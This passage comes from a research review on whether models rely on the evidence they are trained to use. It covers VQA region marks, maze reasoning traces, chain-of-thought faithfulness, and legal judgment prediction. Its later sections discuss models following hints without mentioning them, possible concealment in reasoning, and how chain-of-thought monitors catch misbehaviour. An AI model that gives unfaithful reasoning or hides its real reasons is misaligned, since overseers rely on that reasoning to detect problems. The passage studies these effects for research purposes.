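| Inverted | 71.2% | 48.0% | 75.7% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 72.0% | 48.1% | 70.0% | 49.1% |
| Random, redrawn | 71.9% | 48.1% | 69.6% | 49.2% |

Test accuracy did not differ significantly between the human, inverted and random versions of either method. Training a model to rely on the parts of the picture that people had ignored worked as well as training it to rely on the parts they had used.

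Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gains to *regularization*, which is anything in training that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. Accuracy on the training questions fell by 8 to 14 points. A looser fit helps on VQA-CP because the answer frequencies in the training data differ from those in the test data. A model that had learned to find answers in the picture should not have lost so much accuracy on the training questions, since the training pictures contain the answers too.

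Results by question type support this explanation. On yes/no questions, where the training frequencies mislead the model most, accuracy rose from 41.1% to 65.2% with HINT and 70.3% with SCR. On questions answered with a number, which often require the model to find and count objects, accuracy rose from 12.0% to 13.8% with HINT and fell to 11.5% with SCR. Shrestha and colleagues also tried both methods on a dataset with the same answer frequencies in training and testing. When they trained only on the questions with marks, accuracy fell from 64.4% to 61.3%.

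They then got a similar gain without using any marks. Their penalty pushes the model's score for every answer toward zero, whether the answer is right or wrong:

loss = error against the correct answer + λ × error against a score of zero for every answer

When they applied this penalty to a fixed 1% of the training data, test accuracy reached 48.9%, between the results for HINT and SCR.

The content of the marks may still have had a small effect. On questions whose answers were neither yes/no nor a number, SCR scored 48.0% with human regions and 45.1% with random ones, though the random version made up the difference on yes/no questions. Shrestha and colleagues did not test the 2.9-point gap for significance, and even 48.0% is less than a point above UpDn's 47.2%, which is too little to account for an overall gain of 8 or 9 points.

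### Which correct answers count as grounded

An answer is *grounded* if the model based it on the relevant part of the picture. Shrestha and colleagues count a correct answer as properly grounded if the region it is most sensitive to is one of the three that people's marks rank highest. Only 29.76% of HINT's correct answers and 19.78% of SCR's met this standard, while a region picked at random from 36 would meet it about 8% of the time. Models trained on inverted or random regions did worse than those trained on human marks, so the marks had some influence on what the models relied on.

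The measure treats reliance on any other region as improper, so it does not distinguish valid alternative routes from shortcuts. A model fails if it answers the rain question from the puddle or if it has learned to answer "yes" to questions about rain. In one of Shrestha and colleagues' examples, the question is what a swimmer is doing, and the answer is "surfing". Models trained on inverted or random regions got this right without relying on the swimmer. They might have inferred it from a surfboard or learned that "surfing" is a common answer to questions like this. The 70% and 80% of correct answers that failed the test could include both valid alternative routes and shortcuts, in unknown proportions.

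The evidence that the gains from HINT and SCR came from regularization still holds, because the result with random regions does not depend on the grounding measure. But the low percentages are weaker evidence of bad reasoning than they look.

### Objectives that need the right marks

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VISFIS*, found a way to train on marked regions that does depend on the marks. Their method, VisFIS, adds four objectives to ordinary training on answers:

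- Sufficiency: the model should answer correctly when it receives only the marked regions.
- Uncertainty: it should give every answer about the same probability when it receives only the unmarked regions.
- Invariance: its sensitivity to unmarked regions should be close to zero.
- Alignment: its sensitivities should resemble the human importance scores.

The researchers used three datasets, each with two tests. In one, answers were as frequent as in training, and in the other, their frequencies were shifted, as in VQA-CP. The table gives UpDn's accuracy on the shifted tests.

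| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 36.80% | 31.80% | 28.76% |
| HINT | 37.96% | 31.99% | 27.38% |
| VisFIS | 43.78% | 34.88% | 31.21% |
| VisFIS with random marks | 33.28% | 29.93% | 27.51% |

VisFIS did worse than training on answers alone when the marks were random. With the correct marks, it also raised accuracy by 1 to 3 points on the tests with unshifted answers, where a method that only weakened the model's habits would probably lower it. These results are good evidence that the gains came from the content of the marks.

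However, some of the benefit did not require marks. On CLEVR-XAI, the sufficiency objective alone raised accuracy on the shifted test by 4.1 points, and training the model to answer from random subsets of regions raised it by 2.3 points.

People made the marks in only one of these datasets, VQA-HAT, which uses the maps from blurred pictures. CLEVR-XAI has computer-generated scenes, and the process that generated its questions also produced its marks. GQA has real photographs, but a program wrote its questions and recorded which objects each one was about. VisFIS gained 7.0 points on CLEVR-XAI, 3.1 on GQA and 2.5 on VQA-HAT. VQA-HAT is also the smallest of the three and its questions were written differently, so its smaller gain could have causes other than the source of the marks.

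The uncertainty objective in VisFIS is stricter than anything in HINT or SCR. If the umbrellas are hidden and the puddle is left visible, the model is trained to be uncertain about whether it is raining. That makes sense when the marks include everything that bears on the answer, as they nearly do when a program generates the question. When a person has marked only the first good evidence they found, the objective trains the model to ignore the rest.

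### Plausible explanations and accurate answers

Ying and colleagues also found that VisFIS raised accuracy on CLEVR-XAI without making the model's explanations more plausible, even though earlier researchers had assumed that was how it worked. Plausibility, measured as the agreement between the model's sensitivities and the marks, fell from 28.82 (out of 100) to 22.67 after VisFIS training. Across all the models they trained, average plausibility was only weakly related to accuracy.

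Agreement with the human marks was much more strongly related to accuracy when the explanations were also faithful. Ying and colleagues analyzed four million predictions and measured faithfulness with the deletion tests that DeYoung and colleagues had used on text. Among predictions with the most faithful explanations, the model was right about 90% of the time when the explanation agreed fully with the marks and about 12.5% of the time when it agreed least. Among predictions with unfaithful explanations, agreement made almost no difference to accuracy.

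The 12.5% figure is some of the best evidence on alternative routes in images. When the model actually relied on unmarked regions, it was usually wrong, so most of this reasoning was not a valid alternative. But this analysis used the computer-generated scenes of CLEVR-XAI, where the marks are nearly complete and valid alternatives should be rare. The figure could be much higher for photographs marked by people. Ying and colleagues also caution that the pattern may not be causal.

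Ying and colleagues found that checking a model's reasons against human marks did not help predict its accuracy on unfamiliar data. They measured how well each model met the first three VisFIS objectives and tried to predict its accuracy on the shifted test. Ordinary test accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.863 with accuracy on the shifted test, and adding the right-reason measures gave 0.852. They still consider the objectives sensible goals for a model, but do not recommend them as measures of how well it will generalize.

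### When the marks point to missing evidence

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, argue that earlier experiments did not test marked regions fairly. UpDn's only visual input is an object detector's descriptions of the image, which are often wrong or incomplete. In GQA, the descriptions contained all the relevant information for only 30% of the training questions and about a quarter of the test questions. HINT, SCR and VisFIS assign importance to these descriptions by location, without checking their content. If the detector mistakes a cow for a horse, these methods train the model to rely on the description of a horse when it answers "cow".

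Reich and Schultz added the missing information to the training descriptions and marked only objects whose content matched. They tested UpDn on questions whose descriptions were complete. With these corrections to the training data, the gain from VisFIS on the test with shifted answers rose from 1.7 points to 6.3. HINT went from a loss of 1.1 points to a gain of 1.6. Training attention directly, which Selvaraju and colleagues had found useless, went from a loss of 0.7 to a gain of 3.6.

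This is a reasonable explanation for why random marks did as well as human ones, since marks can't help much if they point to evidence the model never received. But Reich and Schultz compared each method with training on answers alone, so regularization could still explain part of the gains. They also found no consistent benefit on VQA-HAT, the dataset with marks from people. Its questions rely more on common sense and refer less directly to particular objects, which makes it harder to identify the relevant evidence.

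In a second paper, *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (2024), Reich and Schultz start from the principle that a correct answer requires both correct reasoning and correct grounding. They therefore count every correct answer without grounding as a shortcut. On a GQA test with shifted answers, UpDn answered 44.60% of the questions correctly, and about two-thirds of those correct answers lacked grounding. As with Shrestha and colleagues' measure, some of these answers could have come from valid alternative routes, but the principle rules out such routes by definition.

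One test changed the relevant object in the description that the model receives, for example from a cat to a dog, and kept the question the same. The correct answer is then "dog", which a model is unlikely to get from answer frequencies or from anything else in the scene. Because the answer depends on a single object, the test largely avoids the problem of alternative routes. UpDn scored 16.27% on it after ordinary training and 64.36% after training on the corrected descriptions.

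### Marks for each step of a question

Some questions require a model to look at several things in order. To answer "Is there a bag to the left of the girl that is wearing jeans?", it has to find the jeans, then the girl, then the bag. In *Attention in Reasoning*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) derived the relevant regions for each step from GQA's question programs, then trained models to predict both the step type and where to look. This training raised the UpDn model's accuracy on a GQA test from 51.31% to 53.46%. Training on the regions without the step types instead lowered it to 50.33%, and an older method that trains attention on human-like maps lowered it to 49.96%.

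To see how much attention mattered, Chen and colleagues replaced a trained model's attention with random attention. Accuracy fell by 7.39 points, which shows that the model was using its attention when it answered. The test is not an irrelevant-mark control, because it does not show whether training on random regions would have produced the same gain.

They also tracked the eye movements of 20 people who had three seconds to study each picture. In the first second, people with different questions about the same picture looked at similar places (a correlation of 0.678). By the third second, the correlation had fallen to 0.439. Early eye movements evidently depend more on the picture than on the question, so a model trained to match them would learn to look at many things irrelevant to the answer.

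Chen and colleagues examined cases in which a model answered correctly despite paying little attention to the marked regions. In one, the model could have guessed from the usual answers. In another, it had attended to the wrong boys, who also were not wearing glasses. In a third, it seemed to have recognized the right object without focusing on it. None of these is a clear alternative route, but they are only examples, and Chen and colleagues do not report how common each kind is.

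### Rewards for drawing the right box

Vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and can write out their reasoning, have replaced UpDn in most recent work. Developers often have them draw a box around the evidence before answering, and reward them if that box overlaps an annotated one. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union, the area inside both boxes divided by the total area they cover.

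*Traceable Evidence Enhanced Visual Grounded Reasoning* (2025) uses boxes that people drew, and rewards the model for covering all of them and for not drawing extra ones. *SATORI-R1* (2025) has the model describe the picture and draw a box before it answers. *An LMM for Precisely Grounding Elements in Documents* (2026) applies the idea to questions about documents and rewards a weighted average of correctness and overlap.

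*Distilling Visual Reasoning into Text Space* (2026) gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for proper formatting, and another 0.5 for attention that exactly matches the annotated region. A model that answers the rain question correctly from the umbrellas would get 1.6, and one that does so from the puddle would get 1.1. A wrong answer with perfect attention would get 0.6.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Attend to Evidence*, train the model's attention toward annotated regions, but only on attempts that reach the correct answer, because they consider attention in failed attempts unreliable. The attention penalty therefore applies to correct answers that rely on unmarked evidence, such as the puddle. The penalty has a very small weight, and average accuracy rose by 2.5 to 3.1 points on three models compared with reinforcement learning on answers alone. If the method does suppress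 some valid routes, the benefits outweighed the harm on these tests.

In *Thinking with Visual Grounding* (2026), rewarding the model for drawing accurate boxes around its evidence raised average accuracy on six benchmarks. A similar reward did not produce as clear a gain when the model marked its evidence with points. The paper suggests that the point reward may be a weaker signal because it depends only on whether a point matches a marked object, while the box reward varies with the amount of overlap.

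These comparisons set training with the reward against training without it, which was also how HINT and SCR first appeared to succeed. There does not seem to be an equivalent of Shrestha and colleagues' experiment for annotated boxes in vision-language models, although researchers have run a similar control on written reasoning by replacing it with irrelevant traces. Two experiments come close:

- *Think, Look, and Revise* (2026) distorted the boxes used in training, which another model had drawn, to see how much errors mattered. It treats severe distortion as a risk, though one that should be uncommon in its data. Removing the box reward altogether lowered average accuracy on three tests from 74.21% to 72.01%. A distorted box can still cover part of the right region, so this is a test of noisy marks more than irrelevant ones.
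- *Perceive-to-Reason* (2026) gave models random boxes at test time, and accuracy fell. Its trained model lost much less accuracy than the original one, which the paper presents as greater robustness. A model that had learned to pay less attention to the boxes would show the same result.

A reward for attending to the image in general seems to help less. Lilienthal, Mukherjee and Horawalavithana (2026), in *Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, rewarded attention to any part of a physics problem's image that was not white background. With this added to a reward for correct answers, accuracy rose from 8.5% to 9.7% for one model and fell from 18.3% to 17.1% for another, both within the normal variation between runs. This weakly suggests that the location of the marks matters in the more successful methods, but the tasks are too different to compare directly.

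### Boxes that suit people and boxes that suit models

Even accurate human boxes may not be the best training target. *Foveated Reasoning* (2026) trained one version of a model to zoom in on boxes that people had drawn and another to zoom in on automatically generated ones. The version with automatic boxes had the higher average accuracy, 62.3%. The paper suggests that people draw tight boxes around whatever looks most relevant to them, whereas a model may do better with several glimpses, more of the surroundings, or a gradual zoom. If so, rewarding the model for matching one human box would discourage it from looking at the image in ways that work better for it.

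*VisRL* (2025) avoids the problem with a validity-based reward. After initial training on annotated boxes, the model draws its own, and a second copy of the model judges whether the cropped region contains the information in the correct answer. A crop of the puddle could score as well as a crop of the umbrellas. However, the judge is given the correct answer, so it may accept a crop that is not enough to work out the answer.

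Neither kind of reward ensures that the model uses the region it selects. In *Ground-R1* (2025), for example, the model receives both the cropped region and the whole picture, so it could answer from the whole picture alone. *Remember-R1* (2026) rewards a model for looking at annotated regions and mentioning annotated keywords, but a model can mention a keyword without using it.

Some models that zoom in on images seem not to use what the crops show. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) altered the visual steps in the reasoning of two such models, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, and concluded that they appeared to rely on the text of their reasoning instead. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) found that in 83.7% of cases, DeepEyes reached its final answer before receiving its first crop. Pixel-Reasoner inferred an answer that early on only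 21.8% of questions, so early answers cannot fully explain its behavior. A reward based only on the box's location would not detect the problem, though neither result shows that box rewards cause it.

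## Reasoning traces replaced with irrelevant ones

Many language models write out their working before they answer, and researchers call this text a *reasoning trace* or chain of thought. Developers often train models to imitate traces written by a person, a program or another model, hoping they will solve problems the same way. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested whether the content of the traces matters, using an irrelevant-mark control like the one with random image regions. They trained small models to solve mazes using traces from unrelated mazes, and these models did about as well as those trained on the correct traces.

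### Reasoning that a program can check

Reasoning in ordinary language is hard to grade because readers can interpret the same sentence in several ways. Valmeekam and colleagues therefore chose maze solving, where every step has an exact meaning. Each maze is a 30 × 30 grid of free cells and walls, and the model has to give a path from a start cell to a goal. The path counts as correct if every move leads to a free neighboring cell and the last one reaches the goal, even if a shorter path exists.

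The training traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps an open list of cells that it has found but not yet explored, and gives each cell a score:

f = g + h

Here g is the number of steps from the start to the cell, and h is the horizontal plus vertical distance from the cell to the goal, ignoring walls. The algorithm closes the open cell with the lowest f, adds its free neighbors to the open list, and repeats until it closes the goal. Each time it adds or closes a cell, it prints a line with the cell's coordinates, g and h. If the start is (0, 0) and the goal is (2, 1), the first two lines of the trace record adding and closing (0, 0), with g = 0 and h = 3. The next line might record adding (1, 0), with g = 1 and h = 2.

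A checking program can run these lines one at a time. It rejects a trace if a line is malformed, enters a wall, adds a cell that isn't next to the one just closed, or closes a cell that isn't on the open list. It also rejects a trace that never reaches the goal or leads to a different path from the model's answer. The checker doesn't test whether the search was optimal, so a trace can differ from the one A* would have printed and still pass. It tests validity more than agreement with a reference, although it would reject a sound argument that wasn't a search of this kind.

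### Correct traces and swapped traces

Valmeekam and colleagues trained models with about 380 million parameters, starting from random weights. They trained some on mazes with only the correct path, and others on mazes with the A* trace followed by the path. They trained a third group on *swapped* traces, where each example had the correct path but the trace before it came from a different maze.

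Each training set had 500,000 mazes of one type. Wilson mazes have no loops, so only one route leads to the goal without doubling back. Searchformer mazes, named after an earlier project, have randomly scattered walls and can contain loops. The tests used 1,000 mazes of each type, plus three types that no model had trained on: Kruskal and depth-first mazes, which have no loops, and Drunkard mazes, which look like caves. The table shows the percentage of mazes solved.

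| Training mazes | Training text | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard | Searchformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | Path only | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | Correct traces | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | Swapped traces | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Searchformer | Correct traces | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Searchformer | Swapped traces | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

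Models trained on swapped traces did better than those trained on correct ones in nine of the ten comparisons. The advantage was small for models trained on Wilson mazes, except on Drunkard mazes, but reached 33 points for those trained on Searchformer mazes. When the researchers repeated the Searchformer training from different random weights, the models trained on swapped traces still did better on every type of maze. On Searchformer mazes, they scored 87%, compared with 65% for those trained on correct traces.

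Models trained on correct traces also reached correct answers after invalid ones. This happened in 2.3% of the Wilson-trained model's correct answers on Wilson mazes and 18.9% of the Searchformer-trained model's correct answers on Searchformer mazes. The share of correct answers that followed invalid traces was higher on harder mazes. Another model was trained on 50,000 Wilson mazes with traces of up to 3,500 tokens, the units of text that a model processes. It solved 16.2% of mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, and almost half of those correct answers followed an invalid trace. Uesato and colleagues had found similar errors behind correct answers in mathematics.

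An invalid trace may still have been useful, since the most common error was a malformed line, and one is enough to fail a trace thousands of tokens long. Better evidence comes from traces that followed all the rules of the search but led to a different path from the model's answer, because the model clearly didn't take its answer from them. These made up 8.2% of the Wilson-trained model's responses and 6.7% of the Searchformer-trained model's.

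Valmeekam and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct paths. The Searchformer-trained model that had learned from correct traces improved from solving 56.2% of Searchformer mazes to 89.1%, but the share of its correct answers with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The corresponding Wilson-trained model kept producing valid traces on Wilson mazes as it improved. Outcome supervision can therefore move a model away from the reasoning it first learned, but doesn't always.

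### What follows from the swap

The experiment shows that a gain from training on traces need not come from their content. A model trained on swapped traces writes out a search of some other maze, so it can't read its path off the trace and has to find it from the maze it was given. It has learned to display a pattern of reasoning without relying on the content of that reasoning.

Models trained on correct traces may still use them even if models trained on irrelevant traces are about as accurate, since two models can reach similar accuracy in different ways. A researcher could test this by changing a trace partway through and seeing whether the answer changes too.

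Each swapped trace was still a correct search of a real maze, so it contained general information about how cells connect. A control with scrambled symbols would show whether this information helped. In another experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the traces. As the share of swapped traces grew, accuracy fell at first, then recovered until it matched or exceeded accuracy with correct traces. They conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. One possible explanation is that a model can learn to use its trace or to ignore it, and does worst when the training data reward both.

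A trace can also contribute to an answer without explaining it. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that reasoning tokens are an important part of the process that produces the answer, but that they do not faithfully explain the model's computation, even when people can read them as logical steps. Valmeekam and colleagues speculate that the extra text works like an addition to the prompt that makes the problem easier for the model, whether or not people can understand it.

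### Models that already know language

The results for small models do not fully hold for large pretrained ones. Valmeekam and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 Wilson mazes with traces in plain English. The table again shows the percentage of mazes solved.

| Training text | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard | Searchformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
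| Path only | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Correct traces | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| Swapped traces | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

The researchers describe these results as largely consistent with the earlier ones, because training on swapped traces greatly improved on the untrained model. But training on paths alone brought the same improvement or more on every maze type except Searchformer, where all the scores were very low. Adding swapped traces to the paths brought essentially no gain, and it lowered the score by 23 points on Drunkard mazes. Correct traces added 21 points on depth-first mazes, so their content mattered there. The researchers note that Qwen may already have been trained on mazes and only needed to learn the answer format.

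Other experiments with pretrained models have mostly used incorrect traces instead of irrelevant ones. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) trained models on either 22,222 traces that ended in correct answers or 25,778 that ended in incorrect ones. In mathematics, the incorrect traces produced most of the gain that the correct ones did, and the difference was also small on tests of general reasoning, science and coding. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), a companion to the maze study, the training examples for question answering always had the correct answer but sometimes had an incorrect trace. The incorrect traces did not consistently lower accuracy.

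*Shape of Thought* (2025) found that model-written traces that all ended in wrong answers often worked better for training than correct traces written by people. It gives two reasons. The model-written traces were closer to what the model in training would have written itself, and a trace with a wrong answer is still about the right problem, so much of it may be sound. Rewording the human traces to be more like the model's own output improved the results. However, performance fell steadily when the researchers deliberately added errors to traces, which is evidence that content matters too. When developers pay people to write out approved reasoning, a correct human route can therefore be a poor target if it is too far from how the model would approach the problem.

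Training on traces can raise accuracy while making the reasoning less reliable. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) compared a medical model before and after such training on 784 questions that both versions answered correctly. Among the steps the audit could classify as right or wrong, the error rate rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. Keeping only the traces with correct answers would not have removed these errors.

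### Whether the answer depends on the reasoning

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured reliance more directly. They cut off a model's reasoning at each point, forced it to answer, and compared its confidence in its original answer with its confidence after the full reasoning:

causal importance = (1 / T) × Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

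T is the number of tokens in the reasoning, and pₖ is the probability of the answer after the first k of them. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal. A score close to zero means the model's answer was effectively fixed before the reasoning began.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle, with a reward for correct answers only. The causal importance of the model's reasoning fell on 19 of them and ended below 0.1 on 18. On puzzles where it was low, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well. The model's reliance on its reasoning rose consistently only on puzzles where accuracy improved by more than 50 points, probably because it needed to reason to solve them.

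When Yu and colleagues first trained the model on a small set of high-quality traces, causal importance rose substantially and kept rising during the reinforcement learning that followed. They got a similar benefit without those traces by adding a reward for causal importance and for reasoning from which another model could infer the answer. Together with the maze results, these findings suggest that training on good traces can lead a model to rely on its reasoning, depending on the model and the task.

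Larger models also seem to rely on their reasoning more when the question is hard. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B with probes, which are small classifiers that predict a model's answer from its internal activity. On easy questions that mostly required recall, the probes identified the final answer long before it was apparent from the text. On difficult science questions, the reasoning appeared to be genuine. Stopping the models once a probe was confident shortened the text by up to 80% on the easy questions but only 30% on the hard ones, with similar accuracy. These results are evidence against the idea that large models' answers generally don't depend on their written reasoning.

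### Hints that models use without mentioning

Another approach is to add a hint to a question and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 open-weight models. Each model answered once without a hint and again with a hint that pointed to a wrong option. If it switched to that option, another model judged whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. Young used six types of hint from Chen, Benton and colleagues' *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), but worded them more explicitly, which may have made the models more likely to mention them.

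The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 switches. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little to do with model size. It was 79.4% for hints from a supposedly leaked answer key, 53.9% for hints citing a professor's opinion, and 35.5% for hints that the model had chosen the same answer before.

These rates depend heavily on the grader. A combination of keyword matching and three other judge models gave an overall rate of 82.6%, and raised the rate for Qwen3.5-27B from 68.3% to 98.9%. Some switches may also have been unrelated to the hint, because any change to a prompt can lead a model to change an answer it is unsure of.

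Reinforcement learning on answers alone can make a model less likely to acknowledge the hints it follows. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems and tested it with wrong hints. As training went on, responses that followed a hint mentioned it less often, both explicitly and implicitly. A modified method that made the answer depend more on the written reasoning kept explicit mentions stable, and implicit ones leveled off at around 90%.

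*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. A hint might prompt a model to look again at an option and find an argument that it then relies on. The written argument would be incomplete, but it would still have helped produce the answer. Hint tests are therefore better at detecting omissions than at showing that the rest of the reasoning played no part.

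### Three meanings of "performing"

People sometimes describe a model as "performing" reasoning, which can mean three different things:

- The model has a habit of format. It writes text of the expected kind because its training examples contained such text.
- The model gives an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. The reasons sound convincing, but they are not what produced the answer.
- The model deliberately conceals its reasoning. It leaves out or disguises the real reason in order to mislead the reader.

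The swapped maze traces are evidence that a model can produce traces out of habit, as a matter of format. The hint tests are evidence that models can give plausible but unfaithful explanations, at least when a model chooses an answer because of the hint but gives unrelated reasons for it. None of these experiments establishes deliberate concealment, which would require evidence about why the model left something out.

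Young comes closest to suggesting concealment. By a rough keyword count, the models acknowledged hints about 87.5% of the time in their reasoning but only 28.6% of the time in the final answer shown to users, which Young describes as systematic suppression. But a final answer normally leaves out most of the reasoning behind it, so the gap alone doesn't show that the models intended to hide anything. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model's wording was sometimes more ambiguous than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but likewise cautions that this is not necessarily evidence of deliberate obfuscation.

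### Whether developers train on written reasoning

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that the company put no direct optimization pressure on the reasoning of these two models. Such pressure can change what a model writes in its reasoning without changing its behavior. OpenAI wants to keep the reasoning informative because reading it can catch misbehavior far more effectively than watching only actions and outputs, as its *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) explains. In 2026, Korbak and Carroll, writing for OpenAI, described an "ongoing commitment" not to apply such pressure to its frontier reasoning models, though this stated policy does not prove that every training run has followed it.

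The policy is in tension with OpenAI's 2023 safety argument for process supervision. Rewarding the parts of a model's reasoning that people like could make the reasoning less useful for finding out what the model is doing. Developers could reconcile the two positions by rewarding steps only where correctness is the main concern, as in mathematics, but a model might carry the habits it learns there into other work.

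*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper that OpenAI joined with other laboratories, warns that training directly on reasoning might make it less faithful. Leaving the reasoning alone has risks too. The paper points out that reinforcement learning on outcomes gives a model no particular incentive to keep its reasoning readable, and that training can influence the reasoning indirectly even when the reward isn't calculated from it.

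Some developers have trained the reasoning itself, deliberately or by accident. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) write in *Position* that DeepSeek added data and filtering steps when it trained R1 so that the traces would mix English and Chinese less. Anthropic reported that a technical error had exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

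Valmeekam and colleagues doubt that written reasoning is a sound basis for safety monitoring, and recommend independent checks of a model's answers in safety-critical settings. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra give mixed evidence on this. Monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions, so the text was informative. But Astra's reasoning revealed less than its predecessor's, mostly because Astra wrote less of it. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that it had not applied significant direct grading pressure to that reasoning, so avoiding such pressure may not be enough to keep reasoning informative.

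## Facts marked by lawyers in human rights cases

A program can check every step of a maze search but not of a legal argument, so researchers who want models to predict court rulings for good reasons have asked lawyers to mark the facts that matter. Much of this work uses cases from the European Court of Human Rights. In these cases, an applicant alleges that a state violated particular articles of the European Convention on Human Rights, such as Article 6 (the right to a fair trial), and the court decides whether it did. Each judgment sets out the facts in numbered paragraphs. A model reads these paragraphs and predicts whether the court found a violation.

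### Cues with no legal meaning

The case for training models to use a lawyer's evidence starts with what they use otherwise. Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, found four cues that models could use as shortcuts:

- **The word "represented".** The court rejects some complaints as inadmissible without considering their merits, and one dataset of about 11,000 cases counted these as non-violations. Their facts almost always open with a standard sentence about the applicant's name, nationality and legal representation. In other cases this information is in a separate section, which the dataset leaves out. "Represented" appeared in 68% of the training cases labeled as non-violations and 17% of those labeled as violations.
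- **Paragraph numbers.** That separate section comes before the facts and uses up the first few numbers. The first number in the text averaged 6.1 in violation cases and 1.8 in the others.
- **Length.** Violation cases averaged 55 sentences and the others 35.
- **The state.** Applicants bring certain complaints mostly against a few governments, so a model can learn to go by the country.

Models relied heavily on these cues. When the researchers removed the paragraph numbers from the test cases, one model's F1 score for predicting violations fell from 81% to 51%. Adding the word "represented" to the facts of a violation case could reverse the prediction. The labels were also poor. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) found in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* that the court had ruled out a violation in only 652 of the 3,549 training cases labeled as non-violations.

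To remove the cues, Santosh and colleagues deleted the paragraph numbers and used simple decision trees to find the most predictive words. Oana Ichim, a lawyer who had worked at the court, picked out the words with no legal significance. The researchers then trained the model alongside classifiers that tried to recover the remaining cues from its internal representation of the case:

loss = error in predicting the ruling − λ × error in recovering the cues

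The minus sign rewards the model for representing a case in a way that hides the cues.

The researchers then measured what share of the paragraphs that most influenced the model had been marked by an expert. When the task was to predict whether there was any violation, the share was 29.7% for the original model, barely above the 28.2% for paragraphs picked at random. Removing the cues raised it to 34.5%. On three related tasks, the share rose from 39–41% to 45–46%. F1 scores for prediction changed by less than 2 points.

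This is good evidence that a model agrees more with experts when it stops using shortcuts. However, the experts' marks on relevant facts were used only to measure the result. Training used Ichim's list of irrelevant words, much as Ross and colleagues marked the gray patch in their digit images. It therefore did not penalize the model for using relevant facts that nobody had marked.

A list of irrelevant words can still exclude valid evidence. Ichim counted a word as relevant only if it could feature in legal reasoning by itself. "Religious" failed this test, and so did "detained" when the task was to predict which articles an applicant alleged had been violated. Yet "detained" reasonably suggests a complaint about the right to liberty. Santosh and colleagues acknowledge that another expert might divide the words differently.

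### Paragraphs cited by the court

Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2021), in *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization*, trained models to predict which articles an applicant alleged had been violated and to select the paragraphs that supported the prediction. For the full dataset, they used the paragraphs cited in the court's reasoning as the marked evidence. For 50 test cases, a legal expert also marked the paragraphs that clearly pointed to each allegation.

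The expert also predicted the allegations from the facts, with an F1 score of 92.3%, compared with 87.6% for the best model. Predicting rulings is a harder task, which these scores don't measure. Some of the expert's errors may not have come from faulty reasoning, because the expert sometimes named an article that the facts suggested but the applicant had not raised. The expert explained that a lawyer may advise a client who has no documentary proof of torture not to allege it.

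Training on the court's citations did not make the model's selections agree more closely with the expert's. Agreement was 51.4%, compared with 51.9% for a model that had no marks and only a target for how many paragraphs to select, and 53.6% for a model trained to select paragraphs that predicted the allegations better than a random selection did. These differences are well within the variation between runs. The court's citations were a poor guide to the expert's choices because they left out many paragraphs the expert had marked and included others for technical reasons.

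The expert also observed that some of the marked paragraphs would often be enough to justify an allegation. A model that selects two of five marked paragraphs may therefore have selected enough, but its recall is only 0.4.

### Two experts, one set of facts

Both of these studies compared models with one expert at a time. But in *From Dissonance to Insights*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023) asked two experts to mark the same cases: Ichim and a visiting professor of law who had been a trainee at the court. The researchers sampled 50 cases from 2019 to 2022, used ten to refine the instructions, and measured agreement on the other 40. Many applicants had alleged violations of several articles, so there were 76 pairs of case and article.

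For each pair, the experts predicted the ruling and marked the facts that "increase the likelihood of the court reaching the conclusion" that there was or was not a violation. Because they made their own predictions, they did not have to justify a ruling they disagreed with.

The researchers measured agreement word by word with Cohen's kappa:

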